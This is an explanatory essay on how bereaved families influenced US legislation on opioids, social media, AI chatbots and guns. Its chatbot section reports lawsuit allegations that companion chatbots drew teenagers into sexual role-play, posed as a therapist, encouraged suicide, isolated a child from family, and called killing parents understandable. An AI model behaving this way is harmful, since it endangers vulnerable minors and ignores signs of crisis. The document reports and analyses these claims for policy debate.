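No single death set off the political response to opioids. Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and drug companies encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids for pain they had previously treated in other ways. Prescription pills caused the first wave of overdoses. As pills became harder to get, heroin took over, and then fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. In 2017 more than 70,000 Americans died of overdoses, 47,600 of them from opioids.

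People died in both Republican and Democratic towns. The Republican platform of 2016 said that the crisis was "ravaging communities all over the country" and often hit rural areas harder than cities. Members of Congress from hard-hit districts could meet bereaved parents at a county fair and see what addiction had done to the main street, without a campaign group to find victims for them. Such visible damage, which also stirs up local opposition to data centres, can make it hard for politicians to leave a national problem to the other party. Some politicians were bereaved themselves. David Trone, a Maryland Democrat who entered the House in 2019, had lost a nephew to fentanyl, and Carly Fiorina, who sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2016, had lost a stepdaughter after years of addiction.

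Congress passed two opioid laws with large bipartisan majorities at a time when the parties agreed on little else about health care. In July 2016 the House passed the final version of the Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act, which mainly supported prevention, treatment and recovery, by 407 votes to 5. The Senate passed it by 92 to 2, and President Obama signed it. Two years later the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, which widened public insurance cover for addiction treatment and tightened checks on parcels from abroad, passed the House by 393 to 8 and the Senate by 98 to 1, and President Trump signed it.

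Because nearly everyone voted yes, these votes cannot show whether local deaths made any difference. *Treatment Versus Punishment* (Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, 2021) looked instead at who introduced bills, which takes more effort than voting. It sorted all drug bills in the House of Representatives from 1983 to 2016 by whether they offered treatment or increased penalties for drug users, then matched each member with the previous year's drug deaths in his or her district. It compared each member's record only with that member's own record in other years, so a lasting difference between a rural Republican and an urban Democrat could not produce the result.

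When opioid deaths in a district rose, its representative became more likely to sponsor a treatment bill. A large increase in deaths (two standard deviations) raised the yearly chance by 1.5 percentage points, compared with the roughly 1.1 per cent of members who sponsored a treatment bill in a typical year. There was no sign that Democrats and Republicans responded differently, and little evidence that news coverage explained the pattern. This is about as direct as the evidence for the effect of local damage gets, but it can't show how a member learned of the deaths. The member might have heard from a grieving father or read a report from the county coroner.

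The families also succeeded without widespread public concern about drugs. In 1989, at the height of alarm over crack cocaine, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that drugs were the country's most important problem. Only 2 per cent said so in December 2018, although overdoses were killing many times more people than in 1989. Low attention may even have helped keep the parties in agreement, because politicians gain little from fighting over an issue few voters are thinking about.

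### Which victims drew sympathy

Kim and colleagues tested the common complaint that Congress offered crack users prison because it pictured them as Black, then offered opioid users treatment because it pictured them as white. Some of their findings support it. Members proposed more punishment bills than treatment bills during the crack scare, but the balance had tipped towards treatment by the mid-2010s. Sponsorship of treatment bills rose with deaths among white residents but not among Black residents. When the analysis included both, more Black deaths were associated with fewer treatment bills.

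The effect is real but small. If white deaths had risen by two standard deviations in every district, House members would have introduced about five more treatment bills a year. The racial gap disappeared for cosponsorship, where members add their names to someone else's bill. Sponsorship of punishment bills did not follow local deaths, whatever the drug or the race of the dead, so something other than local deaths seems to have driven harsh laws.

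The death of a named victim helped bring about harsh federal drug sentences. The college basketball star Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose in 1986, and the R Street Institute's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* recounts how a panic over crack followed, even though Bias had taken powder cocaine. Congress quickly passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, which set long mandatory sentences and treated crack far more harshly than powder. Bias was young, admired and Black, but sympathy for him did not help other Black drug users. The political scientist Michael Javen Fortner disputes that racial hostility explains the Act. In testimony that the Niskanen Center summarises, he described it as a deliberate response to a problem that was devastating Black neighbourhoods, whose own leaders had demanded that Congress take it seriously. On his account, too, Congress responded to real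 victims and sincere demands for action with prison sentences.

Experiments show the role of race more clearly than the history can. Raychaudhuri, Mendelberg and McDonough wrote news stories that differed only in the drug user's race and how sympathetic the story was. Sympathetic stories about users of either race made white readers more supportive of treatment, but the effect was larger when the user was white. Unsympathetic stories had no effect. In an experiment by Justin de Benedictis-Kessner and Michael Hankinson, described by the Harvard Kennedy School, people became more willing to support treatment after reading about a user of their own race. According to *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy* (Grossmann 2024), this was true of both Black and white readers.

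Readers also blamed users less if they had started on prescription pills than if they had started on heroin. A patient who trusted her doctor is in something like the position of the child walking to the carnival, unlike a user who bought heroin, although the same drug may have killed them both. Geography had a much weaker effect than race, which counts against the idea that people rally to victims from their own part of the country. The two findings are compatible if local deaths matter mainly to politicians, who have to answer for a district, and little to ordinary news readers.

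### The families who faced the Sacklers

Prescription pills had a manufacturer, and many families came to blame Purdue and the Sacklers, who owned it. The company sought bankruptcy protection in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. On 10 March 2022, a bankruptcy court let some of the families speak directly to three of the Sacklers at a video hearing. More than two dozen people spoke over three hours, according to KFF Health News' *‘You Caused So Much Loss’*.

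*'Scum of the earth'* (Mulvihill and Peltz, 2022) describes several of them. Kay Scarpone had lost her son, a former Marine, a month before his 26th birthday. Janette Adams's husband, a doctor and church deacon, had become addicted after drug company representatives promoted the pills to him. Kristy Nelson played a recording of the emergency call she made on the day her son Brian died. She was speaking on Richard Sackler's 77th birthday, and she told him that she would spend what should have been Brian's 34th at the cemetery. Jenny Scully, a nurse who had taken prescribed opioids while pregnant, pulled her young daughter into view of the camera and asked the Sacklers to look at her.

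The hearing is limited evidence of whether such people are safe from attack, because lawyers for Purdue's creditors had chosen the speakers and court rules forbade the Sacklers to answer. The families also could not have had much influence on the terms of the settlement, because the judge had tentatively approved its main parts the day before. The Sacklers were by then offering over $1 billion more than in an earlier version, which another judge had rejected on appeal. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out parts of the new deal as well, and state attorneys general negotiated a third, worth $7.4 billion.

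Victims had a second chance to speak in April 2026, when Madeline Cox Arleo, a federal judge in New Jersey, sentenced Purdue Pharma for crimes it had admitted in 2020. She had postponed the hearing by a week so that more of them could take part. According to the Associated Press' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026), she listened for about five hours and at times seemed close to tears. Many speakers asked her to reject the sentence that prosecutors had negotiated, which punished no individual and included no restitution to victims. She told them that she would keep photographs of their dead in her chambers as long as she was a judge. She criticised the government for approving OxyContin and prosecutors for not charging anyone, but she accepted the sentence.

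Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026) reports that $865 million of the $7.4 billion goes to a fund for individuals, and most of the rest goes to governments for work against the epidemic. Payments to individual victims will probably be about $8,000 to $16,000. Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, told the court that she expected nothing because she could not find 23-year-old records showing that a doctor had prescribed him the drug. Judge Arleo was very sympathetic to the families, but they could not get the outcome they had asked her for.

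### Fentanyl families and the turn to punishment

Families who lose someone to fentanyl are more likely to blame a dealer, a cartel or the government's handling of the border than a company, because most fentanyl reaches users through illegal trade. On 16 July 2025 President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act with bereaved relatives around him. The Act permanently places chemical variants of fentanyl in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs. NTD's *Trump Signs Bill Strengthening Penalties for Fentanyl Trafficking* (2025) reports that anyone convicted of trafficking at least 100 grams now faces ten years in prison or more. The Office of Senator Cornyn says the Act writes existing penalties into law, so it may change sentences less than it appears to.

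The White House's *President Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act into Law* (2025) quotes three of the relatives. Greg Swan, who had lost a son, thanked the President for "stopping the border crossings". Anne Fundner, who had also lost a son, said that families had felt ignored for four years and that "This is what we voted for." Jackie Siegel, who had lost a daughter and a sister to overdoses, said only that it was an honour to be there. In her office's *Alongside Angel Families at the White House, Senator Moody Joins President Trump* (2025), Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, called the guests "angel families", a name that Trump's supporters had earlier given to relatives of people killed by illegal immigrants. Treene's *Trump signs legislation cracking down on illicit fentanyl* notes that Trump had also cited fentanyl as a reason for threatening tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

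It would be unfair to say that politicians simply used these parents. Swan and Fundner evidently believed what they said, and a parent who blames a smuggler for her son's death has good reason to want smugglers in prison. The Act also had Democratic supporters, including Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, an original cosponsor. People who want treatment for users can also want long sentences for dealers. The Addiction Policy Forum's *President Signs HALT Fentanyl Act into Law* (2025) says that the Forum and more than 100 other organisations, some concerned with behavioural health, had urged the Senate to pass the Act.

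Kim and colleagues' figures contain an early hint of this. Local opioid deaths did not lead members to write punishment bills, but they did make members more likely to cosponsor them. The same deaths seem to have made representatives more willing to cosponsor whatever drug bill a colleague proposed.

But the parties were more divided over punishment than they had been over treatment. The Senate passed the HALT Fentanyl Act by 84 votes to 16 and the House by 321 to 104, according to Ripon Advance's *Cassidy, Latta applaud signing of HALT Fentanyl Act*. In total, 120 members voted against it, compared with seven against the final version of the 2016 law and nine against that of 2018. All three bills had the support of bereaved families, and the number of deaths was, if anything, a stronger argument in 2025 than in 2016. The most likely reason for the difference is the remedy. Critics had opposed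 mandatory sentences long before fentanyl arrived, and members could vote against them without criticizing any victim.

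## Bereaved parents in the campaigns over social media and chatbots

Julianna Arnold's daughter Coco died in 2022, at seventeen, after a man she had met through Instagram gave her fentanyl. Arnold blamed Instagram, though many parents in her position blame the dealer. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety*, which first appeared in the New York Times, describes how she joined parents who were pressing Congress to regulate social media. They were opposing some of the richest companies in the world, whereas Candy Lightner had campaigned against drunk drivers, who had no lobbyists.

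Parents who blame AI chatbots for a child's death have since followed her to Washington. Typically a family sues, the lawsuit makes the child's messages public, reporters write about them, the parents testify, and a senator introduces a bill. So far this has led to lopsided committee votes but very little federal law.

### The parents behind the Kids Online Safety Act

The social media parents' main demand was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced in 2022. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require companies to design features such as recommendations or endless scrolling with reasonable care to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour.

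In January 2024 Arnold was one of more than a dozen parents who held photographs of their dead children at a Senate hearing. Under pressure from senators, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Instagram's owner, Meta, stood up, faced the families and apologised. Arnold was angry, but she thought things might now change. That July the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in the final weeks of the session, but the House never voted on it and it lapsed.

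Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, with 75 cosponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on 5 August 2026. In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, thanked the parents in the room for their "tireless advocacy" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The sponsors called the vote a victory for families who had refused to give up (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

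By then the House had passed a different bill, the KIDS Act. The vote in June was 266 to 117, with a majority of each party in favour, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The KIDS Act includes a version of KOSA from which the House had removed the duty of care, the families' main demand. Companies would instead have to adopt and enforce reasonable policies on specified harms, which is an easier requirement to meet. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) carried a photograph of the Lost Screen Memorial in Los Angeles, which shows pictures of fifty dead children on giant smartphones.

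The argument over the duty of care is about what companies would do to avoid liability. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, thinks they would take down lawful material. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for KOSA in committee, but said in his office's *Markey statement on Commerce Committee markup of KOSA* (2026) that he feared officials could turn it against LGBTQ+ young people. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both the Senate and House versions. A conservative and a liberal can share this objection because each can imagine a hostile government deciding what counts as harmful to a child.

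On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block, and Paul blocked it. The bill's sponsors are now also contributing to the deadlock, because they have said they will not support a law without the duty of care. The full Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of November, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026).

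The 91 votes in 2024 may therefore be a poor measure of the parents' influence. A senator who expected the House to stop the bill could support it without risk, though nobody knows how many reasoned that way.

### Teenagers who spoke for themselves

Congress did pass one law on online harm in these years, and its best-known advocates were living victims. In October 2023, boys at a school in Texas and another in New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both fourteen, took their stories to lawmakers and the press. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz introduced with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people, real or AI-made, without their consent. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such a picture after the victim asks. The Senate passed it without objection,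 the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The girls had an easier case to make than Arnold did. The picture itself was the harm, so nobody had to argue about what had caused it. The person to punish was whoever published the picture, as it was the driver in Cari Lightner's case. The Act also required little of the companies, which have to remove a particular picture after a complaint but don't have to redesign anything or find out which of their users are children. Meta and other large platforms supported it. Free speech groups warned that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material taken down, but the bill passed.

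Corporate support can't be the whole explanation, because KOSA had Musk's endorsement and still failed. Congress heard from bereaved parents and deepfake victims in the same period, but it was the deepfake victims, who had lost less, who got their law. The most likely reason is that they asked for a more modest change.

### From a chat record to a Senate hearing

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024 at age fourteen. She alleges that chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship, that one claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that he was encouraged to take his life. She sued the company and Google. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) quotes her Senate testimony, in which she described herself as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death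 suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, less than three months after opening a Character.AI account. Her family alleges that a chatbot called Hero isolated her from them. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) reports that Juliana told a chatbot 55 times that she felt suicidal and that it never directed her to crisis support. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that ChatGPT never ended a conversation or alerted them. The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was seventeen, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length and reinforced his thoughts instead of bringing in a person.

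Figures like these are available because chatbot conversations leave a written record. Lawyers quote the messages in their complaints, and reporters then repeat them. Few campaigning families have had such evidence. Alexis Pluis could not find the old medical records that would have connected her son's addiction to a prescription, and a parent who blames Instagram may never learn everything the app showed her child.

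But a record of what a chatbot told a child can't establish why the child died. OpenAI contends that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. His family replies that the company designed those warnings to be easy to bypass. A jury may have to choose between these accounts. Garcia's case won't go to a jury because she agreed to settle with both companies in January 2026, on undisclosed terms.

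Some families may not get to court, because the terms users accept when they open an account can require disputes to go to private arbitration. Blumenthal has introduced a bipartisan bill that would let families of harmed children sue despite those terms.

Chatbot cases also differ from social media cases in whom parents can blame. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026) writes that online child safety has focused for thirty years on who is talking to a child. On Instagram that might be a drug dealer or a bully, and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. With a chatbot there is no other person, because the words come from the company's own product, and it is much less clear that Section 230 covers them. Parents like Garcia therefore have a single culprit, which Jenni and Loewenstein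 thought was one of the things that made identified victims different from statistical ones.

In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. By the end of October Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep children away from chatbots that imitate friends or lovers.

### How the two groups of parents joined forces

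Garcia had met some of the parents campaigning over social media about two years before the GUARD Act reached a vote. On a video call she told them about Sewell, and everyone wept. Arnold recalled hearing "so many echoes" of what her own group had been through. After KOSA failed, Arnold and nine other families founded Parents RISE! in early 2025, partly to lobby state legislatures. Parents who blamed chatbots sought out groups like hers.

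The social media parents brought years of practice at hearings and press conferences, and the chatbot parents brought a cause involving a new technology that the press was already following. The Star reports that stories like Sewell's helped shift the national conversation about children's online safety towards AI. Arnold calls the two causes "Same problems, just called a different technology." Hinduja disagrees, and complains that lawmakers keep applying rules designed for social media to AI systems that work differently. In Connecticut, for instance, legislators put chatbot provisions into a bill against social media addiction.

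In December 2025 the parents learned that some lawmakers wanted to block all state regulation of AI, which would have removed state rules on catastrophic risk along with those on chatbots. They protested outside the National Gallery of Art in Washington and projected "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto its wall. They also went to the offices of senior lawmakers. Staff for John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would not tell them whether he supported their cause, and other offices refused to meet them.

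These refusals are a problem for the argument about unassailable messengers. People who make it tend to picture a politician face to face with a grieving mother, but a politician who would look bad attacking her can decline the meeting, and few voters will hear about it. He may also be thinking about money, since AI companies and their executives have put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees that support candidates friendly to the industry.

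### The 22–0 vote and the bills since

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0. Some of the parents from the September hearing attended, according to Roll Call's *Ban on kids’ companion chatbots advanced by Senate committee* (2026). The bill would ban companies from offering minors an "AI companion", roughly a chatbot that simulates a personal relationship, and would require them to check users' ages. It would also make it a crime to knowingly provide a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them towards suicide, with fines of up to $250,000. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human.

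Fox News attributed the vote to the families' stories. Mandi Furniss, whose teenager survived but needed residential treatment, said that chatbots had isolated him from the family and told him that killing his parents would be understandable because they had limited his screen time. When Hawley demanded a vote in the full Senate, he himself contrasted the families with hypothetical victims, saying, "This isn't theoretical. These are real parents with real children." He also called them "all engaged parents" and said people had unjustly blamed them, which suggests that some people do blame the parents, even if opponents of the bill avoid doing so in public.

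The vote was unanimous despite considerable disagreement. The committee had just adopted an amendment that limited age checks to companion chatbots and removed the half-hourly reminder that the user was talking to a machine. The amendment also softened the criminal provision, which had originally covered any chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversation with minors. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted yes but raised concerns about privacy. Cruz also voted yes and immediately called for changes to the ban, according to Medill News Service. He mentioned a Texas school that he said had produced extraordinary results with AI. Senators with doubts could vote for the bill in front of the parents and seek changes later.

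The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 11 May, but the full Senate had not voted on it by early August. A companion bill in the House was waiting for its first committee session in May, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Cruz was meanwhile promoting an alternative that relies on parental controls instead of a ban. In the week of the GUARD vote, he introduced the CHATBOT Act with fellow Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California. In June, Curtis and Schiff introduced a third bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework. The SAFE KIDS Act never advanced on its own. According to Curtis's office, several of its main provisions went into the CHATBOT Act and others into Markey's Youth AI Privacy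 Act, and the Commerce Committee approved both bills by voice vote on 5 August.

Markey's bill lost its private right of action that day, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes, so families could not sue under it. This was a large concession for parents whose campaign began with lawsuits.

At the same session the committee split 15 to 13 along party lines over the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography websites identify and block minors. The bereaved parents attended as guests, though mainly for other bills, and their presence evidently did not make every child-safety measure bipartisan.

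### Age checks and free speech

Opponents of the GUARD Act, which the bereaved parents support, rarely question what happened to the children. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the bill's goal laudable but criticizes nearly everything else in it. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told Medill News Service that it wants children to be safe, but warned that a generation without access to AI would grow up without the skills to use it.

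The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has made the most detailed case. EFF objected at first that the bill defined chatbots so broadly that it could have stopped a pupil from asking a homework tool about algebra, or a teenager from returning a purchase through a shop's customer-service chat. After the amendment, EFF acknowledged that the bill was narrower but continued to oppose it, for four main reasons:

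- **Identity.** A company can't check that a user is an adult without checking all its users. The permitted methods depend on things like financial records or a phone account whose owner has already proved his age. Millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank, and others would rather not use a service than give up their anonymity.
- **Definitions.** The amended bill covers chatbots that engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures". A customer-service system that responds kindly to an angry customer might qualify.
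- **Penalties.** The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. A small developer who is unsure what the law means may simply block everyone young.
- **Parents' wishes.** A family might want an isolated teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot, and the bill would put obstacles in their way.

EFF prefers enforcement against particular bad actors, along with privacy laws that protect everyone. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that takes no position on bills, is also concerned about anonymity. She points out that people may want to ask a chatbot about a medical problem or a political opinion without showing identification first.

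The sponsors have answered some of these objections. Hawley calls the bill a "targeted, tailored effort", and the amendment was meant to exclude the general chatbots that had worried EFF most. The bill also tells companies to collect as little data as they need and to encrypt it. Tom Cotton, a Republican cosponsor, argues in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Hawley's office, that children can too easily reach bots that produce horrific content. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, expects the government to win in court because a company has a weaker speech interest in a chatbot's output than in a social network. Blumenthal mostly dismisses the free-speech objection, and warned his colleagues that they would hear "a lot about the First Amendment, free enterprise, and 'trust us'".

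Rules on data storage address the warning from NetChoice, a technology trade group, that identity documents would attract thieves, but they don't address Huddleston's objection, since an adult who has to prove his identity loses his anonymity however well the company encrypts the proof. The sponsors' best argument is that a law relying on a child's own word would have missed the children in the lawsuits. Nhando writes that minors allegedly got onto these platforms by misstating their age.

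### Bans and parental controls

The CHATBOT Act relies largely on users' word about their age. A child under thirteen would need an account that a parent manages, and a teenager would need a parent's consent. Parents could limit a child's time on the chatbot and the use of the child's data. But the bill does not require age checks, which its sponsors regard as a threat to privacy, so a fourteen-year-old who claims to be twenty would get none of its protection unless the company knew the claim was false.

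Garcia's testimony can be used to argue for requiring parental consent or for a ban. She said that she had thought Sewell was using "something like a video game", and she might have learned otherwise if the company had needed her consent. But unlike a ban, parental controls depend on parents paying attention and understanding what they are agreeing to, and Garcia, by her own account, had no idea what Character.AI was.

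Nhando complained in May that neither bill would make a company act on any of the 377 messages that OpenAI allegedly flagged. Congress partly met that complaint in August. The CHATBOT Act now includes a requirement from the SAFE KIDS Act that companies refer suicidal minors on family accounts to crisis services and notify their parents. Adam Raine's parents might have received a warning under this rule, but only if his account had been connected to theirs.

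The GUARD Act fits the Raine case awkwardly. Hinduja says that a ban on companions would not have helped Adam, whose conversations reportedly began with homework and became confiding over several months, because the same thing can happen with any assistant. He also says that the bill's definition of a companion is loose enough to include ChatGPT. These criticisms are in tension. If the definition includes ChatGPT, a working age check would have kept Adam from using it, but it would also block every teenager who wanted help with schoolwork. If the definition excludes ChatGPT, the ban does not cover the most widely cited death in the debate, and only the criminal penalties could apply. It is hard to see how the sponsors could keep the bill narrow, as they would like, and still cover the cases that inspired it.

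A survey by Common Sense Media, which advises parents about children's media, found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Hinduja expects a ban to push some of them towards foreign services, or towards models on their own computers, where no company would notice a crisis. He would rather regulate how chatbots behave, for example by testing whether their safeguards still work in long conversations. New York has taken roughly this approach. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, the state's new law bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user or encouraging secrecy. The law still needs age checks to work.

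### How much has become law

Despite the votes for these measures, only the Take It Down Act had become federal law by the date given.

| Bill | Furthest vote | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Both chambers, 409–2 in the House | Law since May 2025 |
| KOSA, first attempt | Senate, 91–3 | Lapsed at the end of 2024's Congress |
| KOSA, second attempt | Senate committee, voice vote | No vote in the full Senate by 30 November 2026 |
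| KIDS Act | House, 266–117 | Unresolved differences with the Senate, 30 November 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Senate committee, 22–0 | Awaiting a vote in the full Senate, 4 August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Senate committee, voice vote | Approved in committee, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | None of its own | Partly absorbed into other bills, 5 August 2026 |

The states have done much more than Congress. Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, count 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care introduced in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025, and more than half of the states have enacted at least one. They say the lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt this legislation. California requires companion chatbots to follow a published protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's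 law restricting children's use of chatbots on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect in January. Common Sense Media called it the strongest such law in the country, while the industry group Tech:NYC called its language vague (The Straits Times, *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*).

Companies have followed the campaign to the states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms have tried to word state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. This is harder for a bereaved parent to fight than open opposition, because a company can welcome a chatbot law and appear near the families at the signing after securing a definition that excludes its most popular assistant. A company that loses in the legislature can still go to court, where NetChoice has blocked some states' age-check laws, at least temporarily.

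Lawsuits have also changed company practices directly. Character.AI, the service that Garcia sued, stopped offering open-ended chat to users under eighteen in 2025, before any committee had voted on the GUARD Act's similar ban, though the company could reverse that decision at any time. In August 2026 Meta agreed with a group of states to pay up to about $17 billion and to restrict how minors use Facebook and Instagram, although a court still has to approve the deal. State attorneys general negotiated it, and it is hard to say how much the parents contributed. In November, 45 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA and extend protection beyond the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

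Any of the federal bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in committee. Blumenthal expects to do better once Democrats control both chambers, but Blackburn, his Republican partner on KOSA from the start, is leaving the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

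## Why grief shields a messenger on some issues and not on others

Lawmakers who disliked the chatbot bills rarely criticized the bereaved parents who campaigned for them. Families who campaigned over war, guns and immigration after losing relatives have faced more criticism, though their losses were no smaller.

In August 2005 Cindy Sheehan, whose son Casey had died fighting in Iraq, camped near President Bush's ranch in Texas and asked to meet him. The *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd wrote that "the moral authority of parents who bury children killed in Iraq is absolute". But bereaved parents can disagree. Other military families came to Texas to say that Sheehan did not speak for them. One of them, Gary Qualls, who had also lost a son in Iraq, took down the cross that protesters had put up in his son's name.

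Bush had met Sheehan once before, along with other bereaved families. He said that he sympathised with her but that leaving Iraq at once would be a mistake. In 2007, after a Democratic Congress kept funding the war, Sheehan turned against the Democrats too, and complained that people on the left who used to admire her were now abusing her. Her grief seems to have shielded her from attack mainly among people who already agreed with her.

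### Sandy Hook and the vote on background checks

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 first-graders and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, and some of the children's parents went to Washington to ask for stricter gun laws. Campaigners first wanted to ban certain semi-automatic weapons and high-capacity magazines, but The Washington Times (2013) reported that they soon saw these bans would fail and concentrated on background checks. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online.

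On 11 April 2013, 68 senators, 16 of them Republicans, voted to open debate on gun legislation. Six days later the Manchin–Toomey amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed, with 41 Republicans and five Democrats voting no (PBS NewsHour, *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks*, 2013). One of the five was the Democrats' leader, Harry Reid, who changed his vote only so that he could bring the amendment back later (The Washington Informer, 2013). The other four came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, and four Republicans voted yes (AlterNet, 2013). About nine in ten senators on each side voted with their party.

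Relatives of the dead children watched from the gallery. Patricia Maisch, who had survived a mass shooting in Tucson two years earlier, shouted "Shame on you!" and afterwards told reporters that the senators who voted no "have no soul", according to CT Mirror (2013). The senators were evidently willing to accept such condemnation. In the same series of votes, they agreed to withhold some federal police money from states and towns that released confidential information about gun owners or victims of domestic violence.

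The two sides explained the refusal differently. Brookings' *Defeat of Toomey-Manchin* (2013) said that the opponents worried about the Constitution and feared interest groups that spoke for only a tenth of the public. President Obama accused the gun lobby of lying about the bill. The opponents argued that criminals would avoid the checks, and that records of private sales could grow into a national register of gun owners, although the amendment prohibited one. They also pointed out that the killer had used guns his mother had bought legally, so the checks would not have stopped him. This last argument is fair, and it exposed a weakness that Candy Lightner's campaign did not have, because the driver who killed her daughter was a repeat offender whom tougher laws might have kept off the road.

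Opponents also objected to the families' role without attacking the families. Rand Paul, the senator who later blocked KOSA, said that Obama had in some cases used them as "props". This directed the complaint at the President, whom a Republican could criticise without political risk.

The amendment failed despite public support. Obama hinted at a gap in passion between people who love guns and people who want more restrictions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate's failure to pass meaningful gun control 'shameful,' Obama says*. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around* (Goss and Lacombe, 2024) describes a similar gap, in which many gun owners feel constantly threatened by new laws while most Americans pay attention for a time and then lose interest. A senator from a rural state could expect the gun owners to remember his vote.

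Some parents sided with gun owners. Mark Mattioli, whose son James died at Sandy Hook, opposed new gun laws and supported the National Rifle Association's (NRA) plan for school security. Bourdon's *Listen to Me Because I'm a Mom* compared two women who had not lost children but claimed a hearing as mothers: Shannon Watts, who founded the gun-control group Moms Demand Action after the massacre, and Dana Loesch, who was a spokeswoman for the NRA. In 34 interviews and other self-descriptions from each woman, Watts mentioned being a mother to her own children in 97 per cent and Loesch in 50 per cent. Loesch, who said, "I'm a mom, that's why I own guns", confined a mother's duty to her own children, while Watts often extended it to everyone's.

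The worst attacks on the Newtown parents came from outside Congress. When they can't blame a victim, some opponents deny that there was one. Alex Jones, a far-right broadcaster, told his audience for years that the massacre was a hoax and the parents were actors. Some of his followers harassed and threatened the families, and Lenny Pozner, whose six-year-old son Noah had died, moved house repeatedly to get away from them. In October 2022 a Connecticut jury ordered Jones to pay $965 million to relatives of the victims and an FBI agent who had responded to the shooting.

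### What changed after Uvalde

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Kimberly Rubio, whose daughter Lexi was one of the children killed, asked Congress to ban assault rifles and raise the minimum age for buying one to 21. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which President Biden signed a month after the shooting, did neither. It added a search of juvenile records when someone under 21 buys a gun, and it gave states money for crisis programmes, mental health and school security.

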